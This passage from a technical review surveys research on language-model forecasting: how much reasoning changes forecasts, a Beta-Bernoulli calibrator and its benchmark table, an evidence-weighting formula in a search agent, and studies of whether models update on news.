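Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which overstates what it can do. It estimates whether an answer is right, but a shift in its output doesn't show which article caused it. To find out, someone has to remove an article and run the model again, and the stated number then shows the change without the probe. If the probe's input comes from the same replies as the stated number, its output will also vary with random differences between those replies.

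### Forecasts made without reasoning

Reasoning may be a poor guide to the forecast because it changes the forecast so little. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by making a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer immediately, with its reasoning block left empty. On the test questions, its stated confidence showed no overall shift and had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after reasoning. On two sets of Al Jazeera questions, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78.

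The model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer in 4% of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72%.

The articles were still in the prompt, so they could influence the immediate forecast. In the ferry example, a repair schedule could raise the stated probability whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The test makes it unlikely that, for this model, the written reasoning produces most of the stated confidence.

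The token probabilities of the immediate answers also predicted accuracy. Sarfati and colleagues took the eight most likely answers to each question, measured how widely the probability was spread among them, and divided the questions into thirds by spread. In the third with the least spread, the model was right about 56% of the time after reasoning and 54% when it answered at once. The figures were 39% and 35% in the middle third, and 13% and 9% in the third with the most spread. A rule based on this distribution let the model skip its reasoning on some questions, which cut the generated text by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. A similar rule based on stated confidence helped little, because stated confidence reflected how hard a question was, not whether reasoning would change the answer.

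### A small model that corrects stated forecasts

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, from Dai and colleagues, combines a stated forecast with a trained head. Any language model can supply the forecast, because the method needs only the model's text output. A small second model, Llama 3.2 1B, takes the question and the forecast as input, and the trained head on its hidden states produces a distribution over the probability of the event.

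A beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β:

mean = α / (α + β)
variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (α + β + 1)

The two forecasts described earlier correspond to parameters of 30 and 20 and parameters of 3 and 2. Both average 0.6, but they differ in certainty. The calibrator outputs the mean as its forecast and the variance as its uncertainty about that forecast.

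Training on outcomes adjusts only the mean of the predicted distribution. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second loss that pulls the distribution's spread towards that of human forecasts on Metaculus. For the prediction market Polymarket, they used the spread of prices over time, which measures how much the market moved, not how much people disagreed. The output head mixes five beta distributions so that it can represent divided opinion.

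They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that had settled before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that settled between August 2025 and January 2026. Each cell gives the Brier score, the AUROC and the ECE:

| Forecast | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.146 / 0.723 / 0.104 | 0.158 / 0.661 / 0.111 |
| Average of several stated numbers | 0.143 / 0.736 / 0.100 | 0.143 / 0.700 / 0.097 |
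| Stated number with Platt scaling | 0.129 / 0.723 / 0.034 | 0.142 / 0.661 / 0.079 |
| Stated number with isotonic regression | 0.129 / 0.724 / 0.038 | 0.137 / 0.662 / 0.040 |
| Token probability of "Yes" | not available | 0.232 / 0.664 / 0.230 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 / 0.732 / 0.036 | 0.135 / 0.684 / 0.044 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 / 0.742 / 0.027 | 0.133 / 0.686 / 0.046 |

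For Claude, the full calibrator lowers the Brier score by 0.021, but Platt scaling alone lowers it by 0.017. The calibrator's main extra benefit is a modest improvement in ranking. But simply averaging ten of Qwen3-32B's stated numbers gave better ranking, as measured by AUROC, than the calibrator did. The table doesn't show how well that average would do after recalibration.

The token probability of "Yes" ranked events about as well as the stated number but was much worse calibrated. The model reasoned before answering, which pushes this probability towards 0 or 1, as in the earlier ferry example.

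Dai and colleagues also trained a calibrator on the question alone, without any forecast. It had a Brier score of 0.140 and an AUROC of 0.650, close to those of Qwen3-32B's stated numbers after Platt scaling. A trained head can therefore do fairly well on such questions just by learning how often different kinds of event happen. Adding Claude's written reasons to the calibrator's input lowered the Brier score only from 0.126 to 0.125 in that experiment. The small model apparently got little information from the reasons beyond what was already in the number.

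The average human forecast was far better than all of these, with a Brier score of 0.061. People on these platforms can follow the news while a question is open, which probably explains part of the gap.

The calibrator's advantage is clearer on questions from a different source. On 3,208 questions from another platform, Kalshi, Qwen3-32B's stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.238 and an ECE of 0.097. Platt scaling made both scores worse (0.251 and 0.148), while the calibrator improved both (0.228 and 0.059). The calibrator may have transferred better because it can correct each question differently, whereas a Platt curve changes every forecast of 70% in the same way.

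Dai and colleagues also found that forecasts with a higher predicted variance had larger errors, while the confidence that the models expressed in words predicted error poorly. The variance result is weaker than it looks, because the variance in the formula above and the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast are both largest when the mean is near 0.5. The variance and the score would therefore rise together even if α + β were the same for every question. A better test would compare forecasts with the same mean and different variances.

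### Recalibration and evidence in a search agent

Murphy's agent, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, rewrites its running summary of the evidence and current probability at each step. Compared with the same agent without a summary, keeping the summary raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 points with Gemini 3 Flash, but had no clear effect with GPT-5.4.

Murphy also recalibrated the agent's forecasts with a form of Platt scaling that uses a separate shift for each source of questions. With Kimi K2.5, this raised the index by 1.80 points without market prices in the prompt and 0.98 points with them, while ordinary Platt scaling raised it by 1.48 and 0.72 points. Recalibration has less to correct when the prompt already includes a market price, which is itself a good forecast. Near an index of 70, one point corresponds to about 0.006 on the Brier score, so these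 gains are smaller than the 0.017 that Platt scaling gave Claude in Dai and colleagues' tests. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain.

The summary also records when the probability changed. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. In one run, the probability fell from 50% to 5% after the first search, rose to 65% when the agent found the executive order that changed the name, and stayed there through several more searches. The agent then submitted a final forecast of 28% without any new search result, giving the reason that sites with static maps take years to update. A reader can check that claim, but the record doesn't show why it affected the forecast only at the end. WorldAtlas didn't make the change in time, and the average forecast across five runs had been 57%.

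Murphy tested a more transparent alternative, in which a formula and not the model updates the probability. For each search result, a model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen (r₁), and separately if it weren't (r₀). The formula then adds each result's weight to the log-odds of the starting probability b₀:

log-odds of forecast = log-odds of b₀ + a × Σ ln[(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

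The factor a is usually below 1 because search results often repeat each other and would otherwise count too much. Suppose the ferry forecast starts at 50% and a notice about the repairs gets ratings of 8 and 4. The logarithm is 0.64, so with a = 0.35 the forecast rises to 56%. Anyone can calculate what the forecast would be without the notice.

On 80 questions, the best version of this formula scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, while the probability the model wrote itself from the same evidence scored 70.4. The starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. Murphy chose the value of a using these same questions, which should have favoured the formula, so its lower score is fairly convincing for this way of rating evidence.

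*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a related method. The model again judges each piece of evidence separately, and a fixed formula combines the judgements with a starting estimate. Before combining them, the software groups evidence from the same source and keeps one item from each group. Given the same evidence, this method did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than a model that read everything in one prompt. Murphy's formula was compared with an agent that revised its forecast after each search, which may partly explain why the results differ.

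Both methods make it possible to calculate exactly how much each article affects the final number, which written reasoning doesn't. LEAP reports how much the forecast would change without each item. But a language model still judges each article, and the formula doesn't show why the model judged it as it did.

### Updating on news

A useful forecast should change when relevant news arrives, but the main contests mostly don't test this. Metaculus doesn't require bots to update their forecasts in its normal FutureEval tournaments.

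*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) compared stated and token-based probabilities before and after models were given a news item. It tested six models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items, and used the crowd's forecasts on the same dates as the reference. Stated probabilities moved in the same direction as the crowd's in 22% to 35% of cases, and token-based ones in 21% to 34%. Guessing at random between up, down and unchanged would match the crowd 33% of the time.

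The scoring makes these figures hard to interpret. The models stated their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, and every change counted, so a model that stayed at 7 would be marked wrong if the crowd's forecast moved by even one percentage point. For token scores, changes below five points counted as no change. The token score was the average probability of the tokens in the answer, so a confident "No" could score as high as a confident "Yes". The test is therefore weak evidence of how the probability of "Yes" responds to news.

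Yuan and colleagues also asked models directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the researchers inferred the direction from the difference between its two stated numbers. Some of the apparent failure to update therefore came from how the researchers measured it.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models' forecasts moved too little. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that the study doesn't directly compare the size of the models' changes with the crowd's. Its squared errors don't show whether a change was too small or too large. Yuan and colleagues also transformed the crowd's forecasts with a formula that turns 90% into 70%, so a model that matched the crowd's 90% exactly could seem to be 20 points away.

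Jhang ran a more controlled test of updating, using everyday situations instead of future events. Each model gave the probability of a statement before and after one new sentence was added. People had already labelled whether that sentence made the statement more or less likely. In all 15 model set-ups, the stated probabilities moved in the labelled direction, by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. The labels give only the direction, so they can't show whether the changes were the right size.

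The results also depended on how Jhang asked for the forecasts. When the models gave five weighted estimates instead of one number, they used the ends of the scale less often. This leaves more room for updates, since new support can't raise a forecast already at 100%. But in most set-ups the average change became smaller, by up to 13.7 points. Introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the change by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups.

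Agents that do their own research generally make better forecasts as they go. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities that two agents recorded during their searches, and the average Brier score generally fell between the first record and the last. For one agent, the score changed little over the final quarter of the search. Part of the improvement may come from finding other people's forecasts, since in one case an agent found a high price for "Yes" on Polymarket and used it in its forecast.
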